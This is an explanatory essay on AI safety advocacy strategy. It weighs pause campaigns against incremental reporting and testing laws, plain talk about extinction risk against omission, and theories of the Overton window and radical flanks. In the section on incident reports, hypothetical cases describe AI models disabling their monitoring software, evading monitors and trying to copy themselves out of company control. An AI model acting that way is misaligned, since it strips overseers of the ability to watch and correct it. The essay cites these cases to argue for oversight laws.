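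*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to the essay, predicts that American national security officials would oppose a pause in only one country, and that the president would either veto it or try to negotiate an international one. Leicht answered that for this to happen, the officials would need enough power to delay a popular measure for months or years, but not enough to block it. Readers also pointed out that the Sanders bill included chip export controls. Leicht doubts these would work for long, because supply chains can move and many chips are already abroad.

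This objection also applies to ControlAI's plan, since national laws would come before a treaty. Leicht worries that legislators would drop the joint policy with allies that Miotti insists on.

### Weirdness points and false alarms

An older form of the advice comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. In *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely*, Peter Wildeford (2014) argued that people take strange opinions less seriously, and that one strange opinion makes a person's other opinions sound strange too, so each person has a limited number of "weirdness points" to spend. Someone who asks friends to become vegan, support open borders and give half their income to MIRI will meet a lot of resistance, but might succeed with one of these requests alone. Wildeford also recommended dressing conventionally and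 choosing more normal policies when they are almost as good. Social psychologists have a similar concept, idiosyncrasy credits, which is the standing that lets someone depart from a group's norms.

Wildeford admitted that the evidence was not very strong. Critics objected that the number of points isn't fixed, since people can earn more through fame or achievement, and that some influential people prefer to listen to people with unorthodox ideas. Wildeford accepted both objections as refinements. In 2022 Wildeford added that readers had taken the post more seriously than intended. By then the movement was credible enough to be somewhat weird, and weirdness had helped to get neglected subjects such as AI risk noticed.

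Weirdness points are a better argument against making many strange claims than against making one large demand. With its single issue and list of famous scientists, ControlAI follows much of Wildeford's advice. Wildeford even recommended starting with a big request so that the next one sounds reasonable, as an alternative to starting small and building up.

Advocates can also lose credibility over time. In 2023, one member of the field worried that the first wave of public warnings had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the public would meanwhile see useful products and the nearer harms that other critics had predicted, but no catastrophe. By 2028, the politicians who had backed the warnings might look silly, and they would be harder to convince just as the danger became real. The writer advised advocates to admit that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive,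 explain why preparation has to start anyway, and stay on good terms with people who work on AI's existing harms.

One reader replied that AI would still be making impressive progress ten years later, so few people would feel deceived. The writer agreed that this was a strong counterargument. Another reader expected people who enjoyed AI's benefits to conclude that the doomsayers had nearly deprived them of something wonderful. AI has since improved quickly enough that hardly anyone could dismiss the 2023 warnings because the technology stalled, but fast progress without a disaster could still make those warnings look exaggerated. Someone who asks for a reporting law risks less credibility, since the law can be useful even if no disaster happens.

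### Trusted people inside government

In 2023, safety advocates could brief politicians who had not yet formed opinions about AI. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that this is no longer possible, because politicians have heard the main arguments, sometimes mistake themselves for experts, and treat advocates as one more interest group in need of allies. If so, a government's own technical staff become more valuable, because they can test a model themselves and explain the result to a minister who would discount the same warning from a campaigner. They will also already be in place when a crisis comes.

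A reader of Alfour's essay defended this kind of work, including support for Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The reader thought it was still unclear whether such support did less good than calling for an immediate moratorium on superintelligence. The reader also noted that in a speech about superintelligence, Ben Lake, an MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, had relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, one of the evaluators Alfour criticised.

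Working with specialists may also improve an advocate's own judgement. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) describes trying to persuade AI company staff to adopt cheap safety measures. The staff know the subject well enough to notice weak arguments, and Shlegeris can see whether they do what he asks. Campaigners mostly speak to people who know too little about AI to correct their mistakes. Shlegeris thinks people who seek minor changes in government get many of the same benefits, but he doesn't consider this a strong reason to think the moderate strategy is right overall.

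Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that moderate circles attract people whose beliefs sound reasonable, and cited an Open Philanthropy forecast of human-level AI around 2050. Another commenter answered that someone can use moderate methods without holding moderate beliefs. Insiders may still feel pressure to keep quiet. Alfour complained that the AI Security Institute's report on trends in AI did not mention extinction, and argued that the omission was wrong if the institute's staff mainly cared about that risk. If officials keep ministers' trust by leaving out the main danger, ministers will have a poor understanding of what they face.

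### From incident reports to a power to halt

Leicht proposes that governments start with transparency, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They would then develop a market for independent assessment of AI companies, and finally introduce narrow rules to fix whatever problems the assessors found. Such a sequence might lead to the power to stop dangerous training.

Suppose the first law requires AI companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, such as a model disabling the software that monitors it. Legislators can vote for this without believing that AI could cause human extinction, and it costs companies little. To write the law, legislators have to decide which models it covers and what counts as an incident, and later laws can reuse those definitions. A small office collects the reports and hires people who understand them. Advocates can soon cite real cases from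 its annual summary instead of hypothetical ones.

The sequence could stop there. Companies might persuade legislators to define "incident" so narrowly that they have almost nothing to report. The office might not get enough money to check what companies send it. Or legislators might decide they have dealt with AI and move on.

Suppose instead that the reports reveal a pattern of models evading their monitors. A second law then requires companies to let approved outsiders test models for this before release. The office already knows the companies and has staff who can judge the testers, so the bill only extends an existing system. Testing firms also gain a commercial interest in keeping the law, which makes it harder to repeal. But if companies choose and pay their testers, the testers may go easy on them to win more work. Tests before release also don't cover a powerful model that a company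 keeps for its own use. And if a test misses a danger, ministers may take the result as proof that the model is safe.

Now a tester finds that a model repeatedly tries to copy itself out of the company's control, and the company keeps training it. The office can publish the finding but cannot intervene. This gives a legislator a concrete reason to propose a third law that would let the office halt training when a model fails certain tests. An advocate who had asked for this power at the start would have had to argue that the danger was real and justify the office, the definitions and the power all at once.

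The third law is still far harder to pass than the first two. Reports and tests take time and money, but a halt could make a company lose its lead over competitors. Companies would fight it much harder, and a government that relies on AI for economic growth might side with them. Passing the first two laws is therefore weak evidence that the third will pass. Even if it does, it will not stop a company in another country.

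Leicht's plan doesn't say what to do if the assessments show that only a global pause could make the risk acceptable, a question *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* raises. MIRI's proposed "off-switch" is a partial answer. Advocates of small steps could adopt it and specify in advance which test results would trigger a halt.

### Do small steps waste time?

MIRI fears that ordinary political bargaining will weaken most legislation meant to prevent extinction into ineffective compromises. A weak law could do harm by using up attention needed for a stronger one and by giving lawmakers the wrong idea of the danger. Nate Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that asking for annual safety reports makes people who fear extinction look insincere.

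Both sides cite SB 1047, a 2024 Californian AI safety bill. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* describes the bill as fairly light-touch, since it covered only very large or expensive models and clarified how the existing standard of reasonable care applied to them. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of its drafters concluded that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry because its supporters had not been clear about extinction. He concedes that the evidence does not favour either view. The veto shows that a modest bill can still fail, but nobody knows whether a blunter one would have done better.

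Another objection is that small steps cause delay. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that advocates have wasted three years on weak requests. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie argues that a catastrophe may be only a few years away and that Anthropic's Fable 5 model opened a brief window of attention. If attention is brief, advocates might want to use it for their most important demand. But a small bill has a better chance of passing before attention fades, so this argument can support either strategy.

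The accusation that annoys moderates most is that their caution is self-protective. Alfour thinks avoiding the subject of extinction is tempting because it feels professional. Advocates can always say the time isn't right, and if they never raise the subject, they never find out whether they were wrong. Holly Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia*, recalls that when she was starting PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible. When she pointed to polls in its favour, they said voters didn't care enough. Less than three years later, she writes, the idea is moving quickly through the Overton window.

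Those experts may have been too timid, or they may have judged the politics of the time correctly but failed to foresee how fast AI would change it. An advocate can be embarrassed about a demand and still be right that it will fail. The signatures that ControlAI collected are good evidence against the advice never to mention extinction to lawmakers. They are much weaker evidence against Levin's objection to radical demands, because the statement did not ask for a ban.

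### What the choice depends on

The better strategy depends largely on how long the world has before AI becomes too dangerous to control. Suppose that each of the three laws in the example takes two years to pass and has a 50 percent chance, provided the one before it has passed. The government would then have a 12.5 percent chance of gaining the power to halt training within six years, about six times the 2 percent chance of Levin's long shot. But if the world has only four years, the third law would come too late, and the long shot is better. These figures are invented, and a crisis could speed up any of the laws. Levin also suggests that different groups could pursue both strategies, which would make sense as long as the radicals didn't spoil the moderates' chances.

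If time runs out after the second law, the country still has reporting and testing. If companies fix the faults that testers find, each law makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely, even without a halt. But MIRI wants nothing less than a worldwide shutdown, so it sees little value in the first two laws except as preparation for the third. Leicht and MIRI both fear half-measures, but Leicht means a halt in one country and MIRI means weak regulation, so they can disagree about whether the same compromise is progress.

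Advocates of respectability also assume that lost credibility is hard to regain. The best-known test case is Yudkowsky's article in *Time* in March 2023, which drew laughter at a White House press briefing. The extinction statement and Schumer's Senate forum followed that year, so the article did not stop officials from taking the subject seriously. But Levin still heard people cite it against the field in 2024, so it did some lasting damage. Yudkowsky had less to lose than most, because he did not depend on officials' goodwill. A policy institute that advises civil servants would have risked much more by publishing the same article.

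## Should advocates say plainly that they fear extinction?

In the *Time* article, Yudkowsky both warned that AI was likely to kill everyone and demanded a worldwide moratorium. An advocate can do one without the other. For example, a think tank could ask a minister for a reporting law while saying that its staff think AI may kill everyone, and that the law won't prevent this but will at least show how fast the danger is growing. So someone who accepts Levin's objections to radical demands can still speak plainly about extinction. Those who favour speaking plainly argue both that it works and that hiding the fear is dishonest.

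### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners quickly sense how a speaker feels about a subject, so if an advocate sounds ashamed to mention extinction, listeners will treat the idea as shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official was worried about something much bigger, that superintelligence might wipe everyone out and that this could begin in as little as three years.

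Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what one believes to be the main problem, which he thinks people can do politely. A warning that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons is therefore frank when it comes from a biosecurity specialist, but evasive when it comes from someone who mostly fears superintelligence. The speaker doesn't have to share Soares's pessimism. One reader who disagrees with him about a great deal suggested saying only that the threat is real and that society should do more about it.

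In an early version of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares advised people to share their concerns as if they were obvious. Buck Shlegeris objected that listeners who don't find them obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and may not feel free to ask questions. Shlegeris would state the concern plainly but admit that it may be new to the listener. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe, and the later version is worded differently.

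Soares's advice doesn't require denouncing AI developers, but some readers wanted to go that far. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people who really believed in the danger would call those who build advanced AI evil. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that such talk did not make him want to engage, especially after another reader drew a comparison with Nazis. Barak had preordered Soares's book, so the denunciations were putting off someone willing to listen.

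Soares complained that annual reports are a suspiciously small request. One reader replied that a person can want to end most carbon emissions and still support subsidies for solar power. A small request looks odd only if the advocate doesn't explain it. But an advocate who hides a fear of extinction can't explain why the reports matter so much, so Soares's complaint is a better argument against hiding the fear than against proposing small laws.

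### The book as a test of frank speech

In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is as blunt as its title. They wrote to famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. They did much better with people they could reach through a distant acquaintance, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Almost everyone in this group took the subject seriously, and most endorsed the book. They also approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. A friend who had helped draft California's SB 1047, and who was advising Soares on which names would impress Washington, said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of where the Overton window was.

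The editor who chose to feature the essay on the forum LessWrong found this only moderately convincing, because authors collect the most flattering quotations. Someone involved with the book replied in the comments that the endorsements would have been surprising even if the authors had picked only the best. That seems fair, since prominent people read a very blunt version of the argument and publicly endorsed it, which would be unexpected if the usual warnings about credibility were right.

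The endorsements are weaker evidence of how lawmakers would respond. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had endorsed it publicly when Soares wrote. Unlike an actor, a lawmaker who endorses the book may have to defend it to voters and vote on related bills.

The date matters too. Soares's friend pointed out that frankness could work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* who had co-written a report, mostly in 2023, recalled fierce resistance to printing the word "extinction" or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but wrote that entire government offices took AGI seriously by 2025. Another commenter thought that improvements in AI explained almost all of the change. Soares gave more credit to people who had spoken bluntly to Congress, and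 said staffers had already received him well in the summer of 2023. On either account, an adviser who learned to avoid the word "extinction" in 2023 has good reason to try it again.

### Would a franker SB 1047 have done better?

Soares urged SB 1047's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. His friend concluded from Governor Newsom's veto that the bill was too bold, but Soares thought it wasn't frank enough. As evidence that politicians misunderstood the bill's purpose, Soares cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance, who said regulation would protect established technology companies from new competitors.

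These remarks are weak evidence about the veto, because Cruz and Vance are Republicans in national politics and a Democratic governor issued it. A politician can also understand the danger and still worry about China. Vance later read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, and an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause. This answer dismayed some of Soares's friends, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was at last discussing the real problem.

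In the comments, a critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares replied that he had wanted a bill that cited the danger scientists and industry leaders had described and whose rules addressed it directly, not the same bill with more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but would improve the wider debate, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory. He thinks the actual bill did harm by suggesting that annual safety reports could largely solve the problem. The critic thought it would still have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

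The veto can't settle this argument. Politicians would probably have weakened and then rejected a moderately controversial bill whether they had little appetite for regulation or had failed to grasp the danger.

A useful test would compare similar bills, some that mentioned extinction and some that did not, in similar legislatures at about the same time. Interviews with Newsom's staff about what they thought the bill was meant to prevent would also help. But if Soares remembers his advice correctly, he already expected frankness to lose votes. He would need evidence of what politicians learned from the debate, which vote counts would not provide.

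### Is it dishonest to hide the fear?

Gabriel Alfour and Connor Leahy, who led the AI company Conjecture in 2023, think advocates should be open about their beliefs even if they lose influence as a result. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023) describes many people they had met who privately wished that all progress towards AGI would stop. These people thought a stop was politically impossible, so they publicly supported something milder and took care never to state a falsehood. Alfour and Leahy call this lying, because they think anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others has lied, whatever the intention.

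Their main example is responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards, or a halt, as their models become more dangerous. According to Leahy and Alfour, many people endorsed these policies much more loudly than they called for the stop they wanted. Companies could then tell politicians that only extremists wanted a stop, and each person who kept quiet made it harder for others to speak.

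That is a practical argument, but Leahy and Alfour also say people should be honest even when honesty seems to increase the chance of doom. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour argues that it is much easier to believe you have a good reason to break such a rule than to actually have one. Alfour also wrote, in defence of the 2026 essay, that anyone who works at an AI policy organisation and believes in extinction risk is being dishonest unless they make that belief abundantly clear. If Alfour is right, many policy institutes should change how they speak, even if their caution gets laws passed.

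The definition is very broad. It would cover one reader who takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention it, so people wrongly assume the reader takes none, though nobody would call that a lie. Alfour allows some exceptions, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding or refusing to reveal details of one's private life. Other readers raised the problem of confidential information and asked who is supposed to predict the false belief. Listeners who could predict it would not be fooled, and speakers may not foresee it.

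But a rule that forbids only false statements would be too narrow. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* warns that people who feel bound not to lie, but don't really want to inform their audience, will drift towards the nearest deception their rule permits. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers Huppert and Levine count dodging a question as dishonest if it creates a false belief. The philosophers Nathan Robert Howard and Nick Laskowski also think people can be dishonest without lying. They define acting honestly as "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow", according to the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026).

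Their definition suggests that an adviser's duty depends on the job. Officials know that a campaigner for a particular law will stress whatever helps it pass, but they rely on an expert witness to give a full assessment of the danger.

### Lying, omission and emphasis

Suppose an adviser thinks that AI has a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction and that AI-assisted bioweapons are a real but smaller danger.

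| What the adviser does | What the official will probably believe | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a direct question about extinction by calling it science fiction | The adviser isn't worried about extinction | Lying |
| Hands over a list of "the main dangers of AI" that leaves out extinction | The adviser knows of no larger danger | Misleading by omission |
| Talks only about bioweapons at a meeting on bioweapons | AI could help people make bioweapons | Choosing what to stress |
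| Mentions the fear of extinction once and spends the rest of the meeting on a reporting law | The adviser fears extinction and wants this law | Choosing what to stress |

Eli Tyre, who had interviewed policy staff while evaluating a grant, draws a similar line in the comments on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Tyre thinks many of these staff fear an AI takeover more than bioweapons, but talk about bioweapons because officials take that danger more seriously. Tyre wouldn't call this lying unless they played down the risk of a takeover when asked directly, because the danger of bioweapons is real and people in politics routinely leave things unsaid. But Tyre still finds it disturbing that advisers who think superintelligence may transform the world within a few years are keeping this from the people who could act on it.

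The commenters tested this line on a US Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters asked witnesses what risk AGI posed, including catastrophic risk, and how likely it was to matter soon. Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, said he didn't know, called the question difficult and moved on to useful regulations. One commenter thought the answer misrepresented Matheny's real beliefs. Another thought he was only expressing uncertainty about timing. A third pointed out that Matheny had not challenged two other witnesses who had just played down apocalyptic risks, and called this hiding a view without lying about it. Nobody can be sure which reading is right without knowing what Matheny believed. But an adviser who fears extinction could have told the senators so and still admitted uncertainty about when the danger would arrive.

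Leahy and Alfour also blur the difference between hiding a fear and declining to support a policy. They accused Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, of the "loudest silence" about stopping AGI. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views and had often said slower development would reduce the risk but would be costly and politically difficult. At about that time, a ControlAI truck was circling London's Parliament Square, showing a video in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent, so he was evidently not keeping his fear secret. Another commenter thought everyone who saw a catastrophic risk should state it, but that not all of them should call for a pause, since some think a pause would be bad policy. Honesty also requires advisers who think a ban would backfire to say so.

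### ControlAI's deepfake campaign

ControlAI's critics have held it to the same standard. As late as 18 October 2023, its website did not mention that its director, Andrea Miotti, also worked at Leahy's company. A longer dispute concerns its former campaign against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings and videos made with AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the campaign misleading and said it exaggerated the harm and relied on extremely selective statistics. He also suspected bad faith, guessing that ControlAI didn't consider deepfakes especially terrible and mainly wanted to slow AI down.

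Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and said its arguments were in a separate report, not on the web page Habryka had linked. Alfour asked how seriously Habryka thought ControlAI took deepfakes, and which passages exaggerated that concern. Alfour also complained that Habryka had never sent ControlAI a case against the campaign, and asked for one.

They did not settle whether the statistics were fair. Alfour's own essay gives Habryka some support about ControlAI's motive. Alfour wrote that ControlAI began with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, to get its funding started, and later raised the money to concentrate on superintelligence. People who visited the deepfake page may well have thought ControlAI feared deepfakes most, which would make the page a lie by omission under Alfour's definition. The better defence is that ControlAI's staff sincerely thought deepfakes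 were harmful, talked about extinction elsewhere, and chose what to stress for one audience, but a think tank that publishes on bioweapons could make the same defence.

Recruiting people through other complaints about AI may not even work. A PauseAI campaigner tried it, expecting the recruits to become concerned about extinction later. The campaigner got PauseAI's material into a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art, but received no response. After reconsidering the strategy for about a year, the campaigner decided that PauseAI should always put extinction first, even when it protests about something else.

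### A document that names no danger

The joint submission that Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's think tank, CeSIA, refused to sign is a harder case. Most of the ten or so organisations behind it had already signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for international limits on AI, and Segerie says they privately take catastrophic risk seriously. Their text referred repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" without naming one, because the drafters hoped this would gain them access. Segerie spent two weeks deciding and pressed them to name the risks before declining, but still calls them thoughtful people making a defensible bet.

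The submission contained no lies. A list of lesser dangers would have been more misleading, because it would have suggested that the organisations were mainly worried about those. But officials couldn't tell from the submission what the organisations feared.

When many advocates don't mention extinction, officials may also conclude that few people fear it. Segerie's team collected 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that almost none discussed existential risk. Most of the organisations that sent them probably don't share the fear, so the figure doesn't show how many concealed it. But an official who read all the submissions would think the fear was very rare, and each organisation that shared it but didn't mention it added slightly to that impression.

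Segerie suggests that organisations unwilling to warn of extinction themselves could introduce officials to researchers who will. Officials would then hear the warning from someone qualified to explain it, and the organisation would risk less of its reputation. The organisation would still need an honest answer if an official asked whether it agreed.

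## What is the Overton window, and can radical demands move it?

Organisations that leave extinction out of their submissions usually fear that the subject lies outside the Overton window. The think tank that introduced the idea used it more narrowly than most people in this dispute do.

### Overton's idea

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, until he died in 2003. The Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025) recounts that in the mid-1990s he wanted to explain to donors how a think tank could change the law without taking part in elections or voting on bills. He arranged the possible policies on an issue along a line, from the least government control to the most. He argued that at any given time politicians can safely support only one stretch of that line, which he called the window of political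 possibility. His colleagues later renamed it after him.

Overton often used schooling in Michigan as his example. Russell (2006) explains that in the 1980s a politician there could propose small changes to the home schooling rules, but could not propose charter schools, which are publicly funded and run themselves. As people heard about alternatives that worked elsewhere, charter schools became safe to support. The other edge of the window moved too, so a politician who wanted to restrict home schooling now risked losing votes. This second shift resembles the ratchet effect that Levin expects from small laws.

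In this account, politicians mostly follow public opinion. Lehman (2009), a colleague of Overton's who became the think tank's president, gives the usual order as social change, then political change, then new policy. A few leaders can move the window themselves, but most politicians who step outside it face a hard re-election campaign. The Mackinac Center therefore advises people with an unpopular idea to build public support first, because persuading politicians to embrace it is "a steep hill to climb".

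ControlAI does roughly the opposite when it writes to MPs whose voters have never raised the subject. But Overton's reasoning works best for issues that voters already care about. Lehman said in On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* that a Michigan politician who proposed school vouchers for everyone in those years might have lost the next election. An MP who signs a statement about superintelligence can expect most voters not to notice, so signing is less risky than the theory suggests. The risk would grow if the MP then fought for a ban, because companies and ministers would have a reason to attack.

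Some of the think tank's own examples don't fit its advice very well. One is Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which Candace Lightner founded in 1980 after a driver killed her daughter. Americans had been lenient about drunk driving, and all 50 states now punish it severely. But Lightner lobbied for a higher drinking age and lower alcohol limits while public attitudes were still changing, instead of waiting until they had changed.

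### The popular version

Many people now use the term for a tactic. In 2015 the television presenter Rachel Maddow told viewers that the way to move the window was to advocate "super-extreme positions", which would make slightly less extreme ones look moderate. An article on the liberal website Daily Kos makes the same claim and adds that people have to hear the extreme view several times. Lehman told On the Media that this misunderstands the window, which is "not a negotiating technique".

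Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* calls the popular version of the idea a mutant strain. In Overton's version, advocates argue for a policy they want until enough people agree that it is good. In the popular version, nobody has to agree with the extreme proposal. It makes a milder one look sensible, as an enormous soft drink on a cinema menu does for the medium size. The activist Sean McElwee described using it this way on the radio programme. McElwee hoped left-wing Democrats would propose abolishing the immigration enforcement agency ICE and paying reparations to the people it had detained, so that journalists might call a plan to rein in the agency a compromise. McElwee also warned that saying something extreme is no substitute for an organised movement.

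ControlAI and MIRI are closer to Overton's version because they want the bans they ask for. A group that demanded a ban only to make a reporting law look mild would be misleading officials about its aims, and if the officials agreed, it would get a ban it didn't want.

Slow Boring accepts that extreme demands can help. Senator Bernie Sanders's campaign for a single public health insurer made Joe Biden's 2020 health plan look moderate, although the plan would have seemed aggressively liberal a few years earlier. Slow Boring argues that this worked because single-payer insurance is a reasonable idea that already exists in countries such as Canada. The demand to "abolish the police", on the other hand, led Democratic leaders to avoid the subject of even modest police reform. Two hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a large demand helps milder ones only if listeners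 find it defensible.

### Kingdon and punctuated equilibrium

Political scientists explain sudden policy changes differently. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. Kingdon found that problems, policies and politics develop more or less separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists refine their proposals, often for years before anybody wants them. Elections and changes in the national mood bring in people with different priorities. Major change becomes likely when all three come together. Kingdon called this short opportunity a policy window, which is different from Overton's range of acceptable policies.

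In Kingdon's account, advocates are more likely to succeed if they have a workable proposal ready when the opportunity comes. ControlAI's draft bills and the regulation Whittlestone wants to prepare for a crisis would both serve this purpose. A briefing that produces no action this year could also prove useful after an accident or an election.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed another explanation in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argue that policy on most issues barely changes for long periods because a small circle of officials, legislators and companies controls it and nobody else pays much attention. When attention rises and critics find a court, committee or state government that will listen to them, policy can change greatly within a few years. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term they borrowed from evolutionary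 biology.

American nuclear power is one of their main examples. In the 1950s, government and industry presented it as progress, and a friendly congressional committee supervised it. Critics later took their safety concerns to courts, states and other committees. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors even before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Researchers have since found the same pattern in government budgets, where most yearly changes are tiny but very large ones are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

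This pattern is a problem for advocates of small steps, because a reporting law might stay unchanged for years instead of being expanded into a testing law. It doesn't help their opponents much either, since nobody can predict when the next burst will come.

| Account | What has to change first | What it predicts after lawmakers hear about extinction risk | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
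| Overton's window | What voters accept | Few will back a ban until voters tolerate one | Many back an unpopular ban and keep their seats |
| Popular version | How extreme the most extreme demand is | A reporting law will seem milder to those who have heard a call for a ban | Hearing about a ban makes no difference to support for reporting |
| Kingdon | A recognised problem, a ready policy and favourable politics have to coincide | Many may agree, but little will happen until an opportunity opens | Major laws regularly pass without such a coincidence |
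| Punctuated equilibrium | How much attention the issue gets, and who controls it | Years of little change, then a lot at once | Policy changes by steady, moderate amounts |

### Can anyone measure the window in advance?

The Overton window is much easier to find after a vote than before it. If a bill fails, people conclude that it was outside the window, and if it passes, that the window had moved. Used this way, the theory can't be proven wrong. Even Lehman, who has explained the theory to hundreds of people, told On the Media "I have no idea" when discussing what Donald Trump was doing to the window.

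To test the theory, someone has to say where the window is before the outcome is known. Polls may not show this, because a voter can tell a pollster that AI companies should stop and never think about it when voting. Counting what politicians already say in public would miss proposals they would support if someone asked. Insiders can be badly wrong, as they were about who would sign ControlAI's statement. A better test would ask several dozen staffers to judge in advance whether each of ten AI bills is inside the window, then check a year later which bills attracted supporters and whether those supporters suffered for it.

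AI policies also can't easily be ranked from moderate to extreme. A ban on superintelligence sounds more extreme than requiring a licence for every company that trains a large model, but the ban might not affect most existing products. A lawmaker who worries about small businesses could accept the ban and reject the licences. The popular version works only if people see the two proposals as stronger and weaker forms of the same thing, which they may not.

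### Agreement that nobody sees

Polls and public statements can miss support that already exists. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes how people hide opinions that they expect others to punish, so everyone underestimates how many people share them. Soares saw something similar in Congress, where members praised the book in private but did not endorse it. When agreement is hidden, the window could move quickly without anyone changing their mind.

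The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this in 1978. In it, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten legislators privately agree with a statement on extinction risk. Legislator A will sign even if nobody else has, B will sign once one colleague has, and so on up to J, who waits for the other nine.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Final signatures |
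|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group's thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Second group's thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

In the first group, A signs, which is enough for B. Their two signatures are enough for C, and each new signature is enough for the next person until all ten have signed. In the second group, D is slightly more cautious and waits for four signatures instead of three. A, B and C sign as before, but D and E both need four signatures, so nobody else signs.

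The average threshold is 4.5 in the first group and 4.6 in the second, and all 20 legislators agree with the statement. An observer who saw only the signatures would probably think the advocates had convinced one group and failed to convince the other. Advocates can also waste effort in this model. In the second group, persuading J to sign after five colleagues instead of nine would gain them nothing, while persuading D to sign after three would gain them all seven missing signatures.

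ControlAI found the first ten or so signatures the hardest to get, as one would expect if many MPs were waiting for others to sign first. But the model can also support Levin's objection. If one group's extreme demand makes D a little more nervous, a moderate campaign could lose most of its signatures. A call for a ban would probably also raise most legislators' thresholds, so a cascade of signatures on a milder text doesn't mean a call for a ban would set off another.

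Real legislators also care whose names are on the list. A Conservative might watch only other Conservatives, and a party leader's signature might matter more than those of 20 ordinary members. Nobody can see the thresholds directly, so the model is better at explaining surprises than at predicting them. Clay Shirky, who studies the internet's effects on society, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* that social media had played a massive role in moving the window. The model may help explain this, because people can now find out quickly how many others share an opinion they had kept to themselves.

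### Do radicals help their moderate allies?

Somebody has to sign first, and radicals are often willing to. Researchers have studied how this affects more moderate groups, though mostly in movements unrelated to AI. Sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", examined donations to seven major American civil rights organisations in the 1950s and 1960s (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). According to Social Change Lab, a British research group, Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP as more radical black organisations grew. He found no white backlash in the funding. He counted Martin Luther King's organisation among the radical ones, although many people would now call it moderate.

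Donations are a good measure because giving costs money, but Haines's figures can't show why donations rose. Donors may have been reacting to the movement's victories, or to violence against peaceful marchers. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that the causation could be reversed, with some groups turning radical because a moderate rival is getting all the attention.

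Simpson and colleagues avoided this problem with two online experiments involving 2,772 people in total. Everyone read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately, so that it could have, for example, a radical aim but peaceful tactics. The second group was moderate, and its description never changed.

The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. The first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals. It either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and poured animal blood over delivery trucks, while some of its members advocated violence. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either organised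 marches and teach-ins or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both effects are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. People seem to have found the moderate group less radical by comparison and identified with it more.

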